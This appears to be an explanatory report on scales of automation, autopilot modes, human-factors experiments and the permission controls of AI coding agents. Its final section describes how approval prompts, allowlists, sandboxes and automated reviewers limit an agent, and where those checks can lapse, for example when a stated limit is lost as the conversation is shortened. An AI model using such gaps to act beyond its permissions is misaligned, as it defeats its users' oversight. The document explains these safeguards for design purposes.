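The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed how people operate remote-controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms with different degrees of automation. An operator on the surface had to cope with murky video and delayed signals, so it made sense to give some decisions to a computer. Sheridan and Verplank set out ten levels of such delegation.

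*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives the wording of the levels that most people now know. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers the person a full set of options, at level 3 a short list, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 upward it acts without waiting. At level 7 it always reports what it did, at level 8 it reports only when the person asks, and at level 9 it reports only when it decides to. At level 10 it ignores the person.

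CWS has no obvious place on this list. The autopilot does not offer options or wait for approval, which rules out levels 2 to 6, and it does too much for level 1. Rating the pilot's choice of pitch at level 1 and the autopilot's gust corrections at level 7 or 8 would be accurate, but it would put a single mode near both ends of the scale. CMD would get much the same ratings, because the pilot still chooses the altitude without help and the autopilot still does the rest without waiting for approval. The ten levels describe how a person and a computer settle one decision, whereas the autopilot modes differ in which decisions the pilot makes.

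CWS fits better on a continuum that the NASA researcher Charles Billings drew up for pilots in the early 1990s. It has seven positions:

- In direct manual control, the pilot flies without help.
- In assisted manual control, the pilot has aids such as hydraulic power and a flight director.
- In shared control, computers shape and limit the pilot's inputs, as on the Airbus A320.
- In management by delegation, the pilot tells the autopilot what to hold or follow.
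- In management by consent, the automation pursues its goals by itself but needs the pilot's agreement before each new phase of flight or critical procedure.
- In management by exception, it carries on unless the pilot objects.
- In autonomous operation, it needs no attention from the pilot.

Even here, CWS occupies two positions. Billings mentioned the CWS on the MD-11 alongside the A320's shared control, but also treated an autopilot that manages only pitch, roll and yaw as the simplest form of delegation. In CWS, the pilot and autopilot share control while the pilot pushes on the wheel, and the autopilot has a delegated task when the pilot lets go. Billings also did not expect pilots to stay at one point on the scale, and gave the example of a pilot who sets the thrust by hand while managing the autopilot.

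*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an AI agent's autonomy as the extent to which it is designed to operate without its user's involvement. The paper names five levels after the user's role and illustrates each with the same agent and the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

An operator directs the work, planning the research while the agent suggests search terms and summarises pages on request. A collaborator shares both the planning and the tasks with the agent, and can edit what the agent has done or take over at any time. A consultant advises an agent that leads. The agent draws up the plan and asks for feedback, and the user can comment or pause the agent but may be unable to take over directly. An approver hears from the agent only when it can't get past an obstacle, needs a password or wants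 permission for a consequential action. An observer can only read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch.

A pilot in CWS is closest to an operator, since the pilot does all the planning. But an agent at the operator level acts only when the user calls on it, whereas the autopilot in CWS keeps moving the elevator after the pilot lets go. The collaborator role fits in that the pilot can take over at any moment, but the autopilot does no planning.

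CMD fits the scale of Feng and colleagues even less well. On that scale, a user who moves from collaborator to observer does less and also loses ways to step in. A pilot in CMD may do very little for an hour but keeps every means of stepping in. Pressing the disconnect button also returns the work to the pilot, whereas the observer's off-switch stops it.

The three scales also differ in what they put in the middle. Approval by a person is fifth of ten levels in Sheridan and Verplank's scale, fifth of seven in Billings's, and fourth of five in Feng and colleagues'. An agent that asks before acting is therefore near the middle of one scale and near the top of another. Different writers' levels for military robots also rarely agree, according to War on the Rocks, a defence and security website.

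### The case against one scale

Parasuraman and colleagues divided automation into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. Each function has its own range from manual to automatic, so a system has four levels of automation, one for each function. Sheridan, one of the three authors, had also helped create the single scale that this work refined.

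Applying the four functions to each control loop separately shows how CWS differs from CMD. In the inner loop, the autopilot performs all four in both modes. In the outer loop, the autopilot performs all four in CMD, and the pilot performs all four in CWS. A single profile for the whole aircraft would obscure this difference, because in CWS the autopilot decides the elevator position and the pilot decides the pitch.

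Shneiderman (2022), in *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, addresses this question by distinguishing time frames of control. In an airline's operations, automatic systems adjust the engines every millisecond and pilots control the aircraft minute by minute. Ground controllers and airline managers make hour-by-hour decisions about speed, altitude and flight plans, and the managers decide on maintenance from week to week. The pilot makes decisions on a shorter time frame in CWS than in CMD.

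Other researchers also tried using more than one dimension. According to MITRE, an American research organisation, Wiener described aircraft automation in 1987 by how much the computer controls and how much it monitors. An altitude alert like the L-1011's is a form of monitoring, and it can operate while the pilot flies by hand. Sheridan and Verplank's scale has no level for a computer that only monitors the person doing the work.

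*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) challenges the single scale most directly, by treating human control and computer automation as separate dimensions. Playing the piano involves a lot of human control and little automation, and an airbag is the reverse. A mousetrap has little of either. For complex and poorly understood tasks, Shneiderman recommends designing for high levels of both. One of his examples is a digital camera, where the photographer chooses the composition, zoom and moment while the software sets the focus and aperture.

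CWS supports this argument. A pilot who no longer has to correct for every gust can put the nose where he or she wants it more easily than in OFF, so the added automation gives the pilot more control over the attitude. But at any moment either the pilot or the outer loop sets the target pitch, and for a single decision like this, more automation means less human control. Automation and human control can rise together only across a whole job, when the machine takes over decisions that the person would rather not make. A photographer who cares about the aperture loses some control when the camera chooses it, unless the photographer can override the choice.

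The US Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommended that the Pentagon stop using levels of autonomy. The board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of such levels and found them unhelpful to designers. It pointed out that a mission involves many functions, some simultaneous, and that people and computers can divide each one differently. A single vehicle can therefore be at several levels at once, and the division can change during the mission.

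The board also objected to the way the armed services used levels as a road map, with each higher level a milestone. This led developers to focus on what the computer could do by itself rather than on how it worked with its operator. The board blamed the practice for brittle designs that needed extra staff to compensate. In its view, people had misread Sheridan, whose levels were meant to describe how a person and a machine were interacting at a given time. Sheridan seems to have had similar misgivings. Shneiderman quotes his 2000 remark that the published levels had been "taken more seriously than were expected".

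The board's objection to road maps is a weak argument against a setting that a user can change from one task to the next. Such a setting describes how a person and a machine are interacting at a given time, which is what the board thought the levels were for. The board's point about being at several levels at once is a stronger objection, because one setting for a whole agent has to cover functions that the user might want to treat differently.

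The board proposed that designers instead ask which functions serve the vehicle's operator, the team leader and the mission commander. Designers would also ask how the division of work changes between phases of the mission, and what the automation makes worse elsewhere. For example, a computer that produces very precise plans for expected situations may handle unexpected ones poorly.

Airlines had a related problem when they wrote levels of automation into their policies for pilots. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), a joint FAA and industry group, reported on how crews used flight deck automation. According to a later summary by ACT ARC, an FAA committee on airline training, the group found that the policies focused on using the automated systems or on specified levels of automation, rather than on automation as a tool for managing the flight path. The group drew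 on lessons from applying the policies, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of crews trained in different ways.

Still, the finding makes sense given how pilots use the equipment. The group listed knowing when to use "various combinations of automation" as one thing training could improve. One airline had its pilots hand-fly precision approaches with a head-up display, which projects flight data into the pilot's view, when they could have let the autopilot land. The airline found that the pilots were more engaged and more prepared to abandon a landing if necessary. In Parasuraman and colleagues' terms, this combines automatic information with manual action. A 737 climbing in CWS pitch while the autopilot steers to a heading is another combination. If an airline told its crews to fly at a certain level of automation, a pilot would have trouble saying whether this combination qualified.

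### What a coarse scale is good for

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defended levels against some of this criticism. It argued that levels of automation can change over time and that designers can't avoid decisions about them, and it cited considerable research on how levels affect people's workload, performance and awareness of the situation. Mica Endsley, who chaired the report's committee, had worked on the subject since at least the 1990s and so had a stake in the concept, but the reply is reasonable. It answers anyone who assumes that a system must stay at one level for a whole mission, though it doesn't explain how one level can describe several functions at the same moment.

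A better defence of a coarse scale is that people can't use a very fine one. Shneiderman suggests that carmakers think separately about route selection, emergency vehicles, parking, speed and lane following, and says there are dozens of such tasks. If each of these five could be manual, assisted or automatic, there would be 3⁵, or 243, combinations. With two dozen tasks there would be more than 280 billion. A driver won't compare them all, and someone still has to pick a few to offer. Billings made a related point about cockpits, where a wider range of options costs more in equipment and training, and pilots need time to stay familiar with them all.

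Regulators also need categories they can refer to in rules. The Society of Automotive Engineers sorts cars into six levels, from no automation to full autonomy, so regulators can set different requirements for levels 2 and 3. Shneiderman thinks these levels mislead designers into treating automation and human control as a trade-off. He may be right, but categories that mislead designers can still be useful in rules. Feng and colleagues want to use their own autonomy levels this way, in certificates that would cap an agent's level.

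### An agent that may read but not send

Suppose a company has an office agent that may read email, search files and compare suppliers' prices without asking anyone, but may not send anything. It writes a reply to a supplier and leaves it in the drafts folder, where an employee can edit, send or delete it.

On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the agent reads email at about level 8, since it acts and reports only if asked. It drafts at level 4, because it offers a single suggestion, and its sending is at level 1, because it gives no help with that. An average of these levels would be meaningless. If a company set the whole agent to level 4, it would ask which emails to open, and at level 8 it would be allowed to send them.

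Feng and colleagues can describe this agent only by going outside their five levels, to their distinction between autonomy and agency. Agency depends partly on the tools an agent has. Their example is an agent that runs all day without supervision but can use only a calculator, so it has high autonomy and low agency. The office agent is similar because it works alone for long periods and the company controls it mainly by withholding one tool.

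The four functions fit the case better, with gathering and analysis almost fully automatic, deciding partly automatic, and acting mostly manual. But "acting" is too broad, because the agent can save a draft but can't send one. Reading can also involve sending. If the agent searches the web for a supplier's rival, its query goes to an outside company and may contain something confidential.

On Shneiderman's two dimensions, the agent seems to combine high automation with high human control, but the amount of control depends on the employee. With the same setting, an employee who rewrites each draft has a lot of control, and one who presses "send" without reading has very little.

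The critics therefore describe this agent better. The defenders are right that its user needs a short name for the arrangement, and "draft only" would do. That name is more useful than "Level 3" because the user can see from it that the agent may not send what it drafts.

### What a setting can vary

At least four quantities can change when someone changes an autonomy setting. The table compares them for the autopilot and the office agent.

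| Quantity | CWS | CMD | Office agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| How abstract the target is | A pitch and a bank | An altitude, heading or route | A reply that suits the company |
| How often a person takes part | Every few seconds or minutes | When the flight plan or clearance changes | Once for each draft |
| Which actions the system may take | Moving the control surfaces, normally within limits on pitch and bank | Moving the control surfaces to reach the selected target | Reading, analysing and drafting |
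| Who answers for the result | The pilot, including for the accuracy of the path | The pilot, though the manufacturer must show that the system flies accurately | The employee who sends the reply, and the company |

How abstract the target is, how often the person is involved, and which actions are permitted can vary separately. Feng and colleagues describe a capable agent that has to consult its user before every action, which combines an abstract target with frequent involvement. Their calculator agent has very few permitted actions and almost no user involvement. Permissions can restrict the person too, as when an interlock stops pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a landing-gear sensor shows that the aircraft is on the ground.

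Responsibility can also change with little effect on what happens. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money by itself with one that needs a simple approval first, and judge the risks to be similar. The approval briefly involves a particular person and gives them a share of the responsibility, but if they always say yes, the agent does the same things it would have done without approval.

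In the cockpit, the first two quantities usually change together, because a pitch angle goes out of date sooner than an altitude. An agent's designer can separate them. For instance, the designer can let the user set a narrow task, such as correcting the spelling in a thousand files, that the agent can work on for hours without going wrong.

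## Do people perform better with intermediate automation?

The usual argument for intermediate automation is that people who keep part of a job should know what is happening, and so should take over faster when the machine stops working. Psychologists call people "out of the loop" when they have lost track of a job because a machine was doing it. *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) tested the argument on a navigation task that people did with an expert system, a program that applies rules collected from specialists. When the expert system failed, low situation awareness (noticing what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next) was associated with slower decisions. How much control people had kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost.

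Endsley and Kiris suggested the shift from active to passive work as one possible reason. Someone who plans a route has to look at the distances and turnings, but someone who only accepts or rejects a computer's route can skip most of them. If this is right, it matters which part of the job the person keeps. A pilot using CWS still chooses the attitude but leaves the small control movements to the autopilot, so the most useful experiments for judging CWS separate choosing an action from carrying it out.

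### Thirty students and a screen of moving boxes

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, divided a task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They assigned each part to the person, the computer or both, in ten combinations. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, had already described the task and the main results. Boxes of different colours and sizes moved at different speeds towards a deadline in the centre of a screen. Students earned rewards for eliminating boxes and were penalized for each one that reached the deadline. They could not eliminate every box and got no credit for a half-finished one, so they had to plan.

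Each of the thirty students worked through four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation failed at three random moments, and the student had to work by hand for a minute. In the other two, the experimenters froze the simulation three times and asked the student about the state of the task. The table shows six of the ten combinations.

| Combination | Who generates options | Who selects | Who implements | Result |
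|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual Control | Student | Student | Student | Most boxes missed |
| Action Support | Student | Student | Both | Many boxes dealt with |
| Batch Processing | Student | Student | Computer | Many boxes dealt with, poor recovery after failures |
| Rigid System | Computer | Student | Computer | Among the fewest boxes missed |
| Automated Decision Making | Both | Computer | Computer | Among the fewest boxes missed, poor recovery after failures |
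| Full Automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Better understanding of the task |

Students dealt with the most boxes when they did the planning and choosing themselves and the computer helped carry out their choices. This is encouraging for CWS, which divides the work in roughly the same way. But students let the fewest boxes through when the computer did some or all of the planning. The best middle setting therefore depends on whether the designer mainly wants to get a lot done or to avoid omissions.

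Endsley and Kaber also found that performance was significantly worse when the student and the computer both generated options than when either did it alone. Kaber and Endsley suspected that the students were overloaded because they had to plan while also dealing with the computer's part of the work.

The failures are more relevant to the accidents in CWS. Students recovered better if they had been selecting boxes one at a time than if they had been using Batch Processing or Automated Decision Making, which both made them line up boxes in advance for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley thought the students who lined up boxes had been concentrating on future boxes and ignoring the present state of the system, including that the computer had stopped.

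CWS resembles Batch Processing in how it divides the four functions, since the pilot generates and selects while the autopilot moves the control surfaces. But CWS has no queue, because a new push replaces the old target. A route in the flight management computer is much closer to a queue, because the crew can enter its turns and altitudes hours ahead. So if the students' poor recovery did come from queuing, the result is more relevant to CMD than to CWS.

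The results on awareness don't fit as easily with the usual case for a middle setting. The students understood the task best in combinations where the computer selected the strategy or helped to select it, including Full Automation. Kaber and Endsley attributed this to the students having less to do and so more time to look at the boxes. Having a job to do may keep a person's attention on a system, but a demanding job can also leave too little attention for understanding it.

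The experiment was small for comparing ten conditions. Thirty students did four trials each, for a total of 120. If the trials were divided equally, each condition had twelve, and only six of those included failures.

### How long can people just watch?

The box trials were also short. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM on what designers of AI assistants can learn from aviation, cites a classic study in which people watched a display for rare events. Even highly motivated people struggled to stay attentive for more than about half an hour. A student who understands a fully automated task after ten minutes might not be following it after an hour.

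Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Designers often left the operator to handle abnormal conditions. According to a summary of the argument in *Communications of the ACM*, the operator has been paying attention elsewhere, and the skills needed to take over have faded through lack of use.

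CWS solves only part of this problem. During a climb or a series of turns, the pilot often chooses a new attitude, which is a reason to keep looking at the instruments. In smooth, level cruise, the pilot may have almost nothing to do and mostly monitors again, without an altitude hold to rely on.

Fading attention does not explain Flight 401 very well. The descent lasted less than five minutes, and the crew had plenty to do, but none of that work would have shown them their altitude. Giving a person more work helps only if it makes them look at whatever might go wrong.

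Adaptive cruise control in cars is another example. It keeps a set speed and slows the car to stay behind the vehicle ahead, while the driver steers. Communications of the ACM cites studies in which drivers using it became less aware of hazards and took longer to respond to them, even though they were still actively controlling part of the driving. A 737 pilot who sets pitch with the column while the autopilot follows a heading may likewise pay close attention to the climb and little to the heading.

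An automatic inner loop can also hide a developing fault. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 plunged about 30,000 feet over the Pacific after an engine lost power in cruise. Kaber and Endsley, describing what is evidently the same event, explain that the pilot did not know about a gradual engine failure because the autopilot was compensating for it. An aircraft with less thrust on one side tends to turn and roll towards that side, so a pilot flying by hand would have had to apply more and more control to keep it straight.

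An attitude hold in CWS would also have hidden some of this. As the engine weakened, the inner loop would have increased its correction to hold the target bank. The pilot would have chosen the aircraft's attitude without feeling how much correction it took to maintain it. CWS may therefore keep pilots aware of where the aircraft is going but leave them unaware that it is becoming difficult to fly.

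### The trade between routine work and failure

Single experiments like these disagree, so in 2014 Onnasch and three colleagues pooled 18 of them in a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier studies. Critics later began to attack their conclusion in print, and two years after that Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defended it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation). The lumberjack effect, named for the idea that taller trees fall harder, is that the more a system automates, the better people perform with it in routine conditions and the worse they perform when it fails.

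The experiments measured different things, such as the time taken to find a fault or the accuracy of a decision, and few reported the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis used ranks. It ranked the conditions within each experiment once by degree of automation and once by performance, treating performance differences that were not statistically significant as ties. The correlation between the two rankings runs from −1, where performance gets worse with every step up in automation, to +1, where it improves with every step.

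Routine performance tended to be better with more automation, with an average correlation of +0.51 across 16 experiments. Performance tended to be worse when people had to take over completely after a breakdown, with an average correlation of −0.34 across nine experiments. Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased, with an average correlation of −0.29, but only five of the eleven experiments that measured it found a fall. Four found no effect and two found a rise.

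These averages do not show that an intermediate setting is best. If each added degree of automation improves routine performance but reduces people's ability to recover from failures, an intermediate setting gives intermediate levels of both. Whether that is preferable depends on how often the system fails and how bad a failure is. Suppose, for illustration, that a more automated setting saves the equivalent of $1 on every flight but makes each failure cost $500 more. It is worth using only if failures happen less than once in 500 flights. An airline and a hobby pilot with the same autopilot could reasonably choose different settings.

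The trade-off looked steeper in six experiments that compared help with analysing information against help with selecting actions. The correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The second figure is tentative, because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown. Still, the finding makes sense, because a person who has been deciding what to do has had to keep the reasons in mind, and needs them when the help disappears.

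CWS falls on both sides of this boundary because the pilot selects the attitude and the autopilot selects the control movements. If the pattern holds for aircraft, a pilot whose autopilot stops working after an hour in CWS should be well prepared to decide where to fly, but less prepared to hold the aircraft steady by hand.

More automation does not reliably reduce workload either. The meta-analysis found only a weak tendency for people to report less workload as automation increased, and two of the twelve experiments on this found the reverse. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) notes that automation can make an operator's load more diffuse without reducing it, which can harm the whole system's performance. For the captain of the 737 near Denver, the autopilot had replaced the task of flying with the task of watching the mode display.

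### Does the trade hold for professionals?

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study how crews run complex industrial plants, doubt that these findings apply to trained people doing real work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used anyone other than students. In one of the four, military personnel planning drone routes, which was not their speciality, did worse in routine conditions with more automation. In another, the degree of automation made no significant difference to air traffic controllers on any of six measures.

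The third study used active-duty military personnel in a futuristic scenario and found no effect on routine performance or awareness. The fourth, by Sarter and Schroeder, tested airline pilots in a full simulator and found that routine performance improved with automation. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the trade-off might hold for simple laboratory tasks but found little evidence of it in complex work.

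They have a good point about the shortage of evidence, but their summary is a little unfair to the pilots' experiment. The 2014 meta-analysis cites that experiment as an example of the full trade-off, in which pilots also did worse when the automation failed. The table Jamieson and Skraaning used counted only failures where people had to take over the whole task, so it left out the experiment's results after a failure. Four experiments are also too few to show that professionals avoid this trade-off.

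*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) then reported a more demanding test. Licensed nuclear power crews carried out realistic procedures in a full control-room simulator, where a computerised procedure system gave them either no help or one of three degrees of automation. The crews' awareness rose as the help increased, and the experiment found no effect on workload or on performance after a failure. The lumberjack account had predicted that more help would reduce awareness and make the crews worse at managing failures.

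Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested failures of the plant's equipment rather than failures of the automated aid. In one scenario, a valve in the plant's pressure relief system did not close, but the computerised procedures kept working. An aid designed to help with such faults might well improve a crew's response to a stuck valve. To test the lumberjack effect, the experimenters would have had to remove the aid or make it give wrong steps.

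This objection seems logically right to me, but it narrows the effect that Wickens and colleagues are defending. Operators must handle faults in the plant or aircraft as well as faults in the automation. If more automation helps with plant and aircraft faults but hurts with automation faults, its overall value depends on which kind is more common.

The reply also criticised how the experiment measured awareness, which was by asking crews to rate how important various readings were to the situation. Wickens and colleagues argued that an operator can know a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open or closed. Similarly, everyone in the cockpit of Flight 401 would have said that altitude was important, but for several minutes none of them knew the plane's altitude.

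The experiment also had only eight crews in each condition, which may have been too few to detect a difference in how they handled failures. It did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether routine performance and recovery traded off. The crews' own ratings of being out of the loop did fit the lumberjack account, and Wickens and colleagues thought that Jamieson and Skraaning had been too quick to discount them.

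The trade-off is well supported for students who lose a computer's help in a laboratory task, but the dispute leaves it unsettled for professionals. Airline pilots resemble the nuclear crews more than the students because they train for years, work in pairs and follow written procedures. That is a reason not to draw very confident conclusions about CWS from the meta-analysis, in either direction.

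### Experiments on autopilots

In Hugh Bergeron's NASA study, published in 1981, pilots flew instrument approaches alone in a simulated single-engine aircraft. They used five grades of automation, from no autopilot to one that followed the approach path sideways and vertically. The heading-select mode, in which the pilot sets a heading with a knob, made the largest difference to workload. Pilots made the most blunders with the most automated grade.

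Of these experiments, this one is the best evidence for something like CWS. Heading select is a command mode, but like CWS it holds a target set by the pilot until the pilot chooses another. It relieved the pilot of constant steering and left the pilot to work out where to go next. A pilot is also less likely to move a knob than a wheel by leaning on it, and the selected heading stays visible on the panel.

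The study still does not show that CWS would do as well. A heading stays useful longer than a bank angle, and the pilot can often take it directly from a chart or an air traffic control instruction. To turn to the same heading in CWS, the pilot has to set a bank, watch the compass and then level the wings at the right moment.

NASA and Boeing's work on the research 737 compared versions of CWS that held different targets. NASA wanted pilots to be able to fly steep, curved approaches that would fit more traffic into busy airports and keep noise away from houses. Foulkes reports simulator tests in which the aircraft banked to about 20 degrees and levelled its wings some 20 seconds later. With the design that held a bank angle, the target bank oscillated briefly when the wings came level and the system began to hold the aircraft's track over the ground. The target bank oscillated at both the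 start and end of the turn with the design that held the turn's curvature.

The cause was an extra feedback loop that compared the aircraft's sideways acceleration with the acceleration the turn required. The design that held curvature used this loop all the time, and the design that held bank used it only with the wings level. Holding curvature, the more abstract target, meant the pilot didn't have to adjust the bank for wind, but the system had to make more corrections.

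Such tests measure how the aircraft responds to a set input, so they cannot show which design pilots fly better. They do show that designers can give CWS a more useful target without turning it into CMD. Once Foulkes's revised design was holding a track, the pilot could also change that track by half a degree with a thumb switch. The main attitude display showed both the actual bank and the bank the pilot had commanded, which was the autopilot's target.

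### Two forces on one steering wheel

In a car with haptic (touch-based) shared control, the driver and the machine both apply force to the same steering wheel, and the wheel's position steers the car. In a 2012 review, Abbink, Mulder and Boer reported short-term benefits in experiments, including more accurate control with less effort. They were less sure about the long term, because drivers might come to rely on the guidance or lose skill.

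A simple model treats the driver's arms and the machine as two springs that pull the wheel towards different angles. If nothing else acts on the wheel, it settles at a weighted average:

wheel angle = (a × driver's angle + b × machine's angle) ÷ (a + b)

Here a is the stiffness of the driver's arms and b is the strength of the machine's guidance. Suppose the driver wants 4 degrees and the machine's target is 12. If a is 3 and b is 1, the wheel settles at 6 degrees, and the driver can feel a pull towards a sharper turn. If the designer raises b to 3, the wheel settles at 8. If the driver lets go, a falls to zero and the wheel moves to 12.

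Haptic shared control differs from CWS mainly in what happens after the person lets go. The car follows the machine's planned path when the driver relaxes, whereas the autopilot in CWS has no path of its own. A driver can also feel from the pull on the wheel that the machine's path differs from their own, and CWS gives pilots no such cue.

The horse-and-rider model, which Frank Flemisch and colleagues developed at NASA in 2003, suggests a way to adjust this kind of sharing. A rider on a tight rein directs the horse closely, and on a loose rein leaves more of the path to the horse, which can see and avoid obstacles. The rider can move smoothly between the two and can feel through the reins what the horse is about to do. In the spring model, loosening the rein means lowering a or raising b. This adjustment is continuous, so it avoids the sudden mode changes of a three-position paddle.

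This is clearly appealing after the accidents in CWS, but it requires a machine that can avoid danger on its own, as a horse left alone near a cliff usually does. An L-1011 in attitude hold couldn't do that, so a loose rein would not have helped.

Averaging can also be worse than letting either side decide. Suppose the driver wants to pass an obstacle in the middle of the road on the left and turns the wheel 10 degrees that way, while the machine pulls just as strongly for 10 degrees to the right. The average is zero, so the car goes straight toward the obstacle. Shared force works well when the driver and machine steer slightly differently along the same path, but when they steer toward different paths, one has to yield. CWS avoids this problem because only the pilot chooses the path.

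Many cars already share steering more crudely, with a system that keeps the car in the centre of its lane. Designers have to decide what the system does when the driver turns the wheel. If it switches off, a driver who wants to move slightly away from a lorry has to turn it on again afterwards, which is a reason to leave the wheel alone. If it yields and then resumes, the driver can make small corrections without having to turn it back on, and so has more reason to stay involved.

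Pilots of newer 737s could have the same incentive, since pushing on the column disconnects the autopilot. The incentive is probably weaker for them because they have other ways to adjust the flight path and are trained in when to use them. But if every human input ends the automation, designers should expect people to make fewer inputs.

### What the experiments leave out

In most of these experiments, the automation failed by no longer helping or by giving bad advice. In the reversions on Flight 401 and the 737s, the autopilot kept working but held something other than what the crew thought it was holding. When the computer stops eliminating boxes, a student soon sees them reach the deadline, but when an autopilot changes from holding altitude to holding pitch, the aircraft stays steady and the error builds up slowly. Flight 401 began to descend at 200 feet per minute, a rate at which losing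 250 feet would take 75 seconds.

The box experiment's measure of recovery therefore fits an autopilot disconnection better than a reversion to CWS. After a disconnection, the crew hear a warning and have to fly by hand, so how well they do depends on their skill and awareness. If the autopilot silently reverts to CWS, they first have to notice the change, and someone who recovered quickly in the laboratory could still miss it.

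A direct test would not be hard to design. Pilots in a simulator could fly level in CMD while dealing with a minor fault, such as a failed indicator light. For one group of crews, the autopilot would switch to CWS pitch, and only the letters on the display would change. For a second group, a sound would accompany the same switch. For a third, the autopilot would disconnect with the usual warning. The experimenters would record how far the aircraft strayed before anyone corrected it. A fourth group could select CWS themselves, which would separate the effects of the mode from the effects of entering it by surprise.

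The answer probably depends on training. Jamieson and Skraaning describe the laboratory tasks as ones students can do after a few hours' practice, whereas airlines routinely put faults into simulator sessions so that crews learn to diagnose them. Airlines could also train crews to diagnose reversions by having an instructor change the mode without warning during a busy approach.

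## What control settings do deployed AI agents offer, and how do people use them?

Most autonomy settings in today's AI agents are permission rules that determine which actions an agent may take before a person is involved, and what happens when it proposes anything else. Coding agents have the most detailed settings. An agent asked to fix a bug may edit several files, run the program's tests, download a library and send the result to a shared code repository. The first two steps are usually easy to undo, but the last two can let in malicious software or disrupt colleagues' work, so a programmer may want different rules for them.

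### How software stops an agent from acting

The language model inside an agent produces text that describes an action, such as a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system), and a surrounding program carries out the action. Developers put their controls in or around that program.

An approval prompt shows the proposed action and waits for a person to allow or refuse it. If the person refuses, the agent can propose something else. Prompts let the person judge each action, but they slow the work and help only if the person reads the action and understands what it would do.

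An allowlist is a set of rules for which actions an agent can take without asking the user. Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can set rules that allow, prompt for or forbid shell commands based on how the commands begin. Allowing every command that starts with "python", rather than just one test command, lets the agent run any Python program, including one that deletes files.

A sandbox limits what a running command can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex enforces these limits with the operating system's security features. If a command tries to write outside the permitted folder, the operating system blocks it, whatever its purpose. But a sandbox doesn't prevent bad edits inside the folder. Codex partly compensates by keeping the project's version history read-only, so a bad edit should not destroy the record of earlier versions.

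An automated reviewer is a second AI model that reads proposed actions and allows or blocks them. Codex's reviewer weighs an action's risk against how clearly the user authorized it. It denies actions it rates as critical risks and allows high-risk ones only if the user has given enough authorization. If the review crashes or times out, the action does not run. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the main things the reviewer should block, such as sending passwords to untrusted destinations and causing irreversible damage.

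### What coding agents do without asking

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, combines these controls into six modes. The table is based on Anthropic's *Permission modes* and leaves out some exceptions.

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files in the project folder, and commands that change nothing | The person allows or refuses each one |
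| Accept edits | The same, plus editing, copying, moving and deleting files in the project folder | The person allows or refuses each one |
| Plan | Reading and exploring | Edits wait until the person approves a written plan |
| Auto | Reading files, and editing them in the project folder | An automated reviewer allows or blocks each one |
| Don't ask | Whatever Manual would run, plus anything on the allowlist | The program refuses them |
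| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | The program still prompts for or refuses a few dangerous actions |

When Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the automated reviewer in March 2026, Claude Code asked by default before every file edit and shell command. Auto is now the default when a person works with Claude Code in a terminal or the VS Code editor, so new users start with an agent that rarely asks and must change the setting if they want it to ask more often.

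In auto mode, the program first checks the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. It then allows reading and ordinary edits in the project folder. Everything else goes to the reviewer, which blocks actions such as deploying software to customers or deleting files that existed before the session, unless the user has specifically asked for them. The program shows the reviewer the user's messages and the agent's actions, but normally withholds the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. This keeps hostile text on a web page from reaching the reviewer directly.

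The user can also set a limit in ordinary words. If someone types "don't push", telling the agent not to send its changes to the shared repository, the reviewer blocks any attempt until the user lifts the limit. But the reviewer finds the limit by rereading the conversation, and the program sometimes shortens long conversations to save space. Anthropic warns that the limit can be lost if the message stating it is removed, and recommends a written deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

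Parts of the interface to Anthropic's agent would be familiar to a 737 pilot. A status bar at the bottom of the screen shows the active mode, and pressing Shift+Tab switches to the next one. In plan mode, Shift+Tab normally leaves the mode, but if a finished plan is waiting for approval, it approves the plan and the agent starts editing. Anthropic tells users to press Escape first if they only want to leave. Mode errors happen when the same keystroke does different things depending on the state of the system.

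Claude Code also pauses auto mode and reverts to asking the person for approval if the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. This is less dangerous than an L-1011 silently losing altitude hold, because the person sees a prompt and the agent waits for an answer. When the agent is running unattended, the program refuses the action and the agent keeps working.

Codex has one setting for what the agent can do, the sandbox mode, and another for when it must ask for approval, the approval policy. Claude Code's modes combine the two. In Codex's usual preset, as of June 2026, the agent can read files, edit them and run commands in the project folder without asking, but needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. A user can also combine a read-only sandbox with a policy of never asking. This combination has no obvious place on a single scale of autonomy, because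 the agent never stops for approval but also can't change any files.

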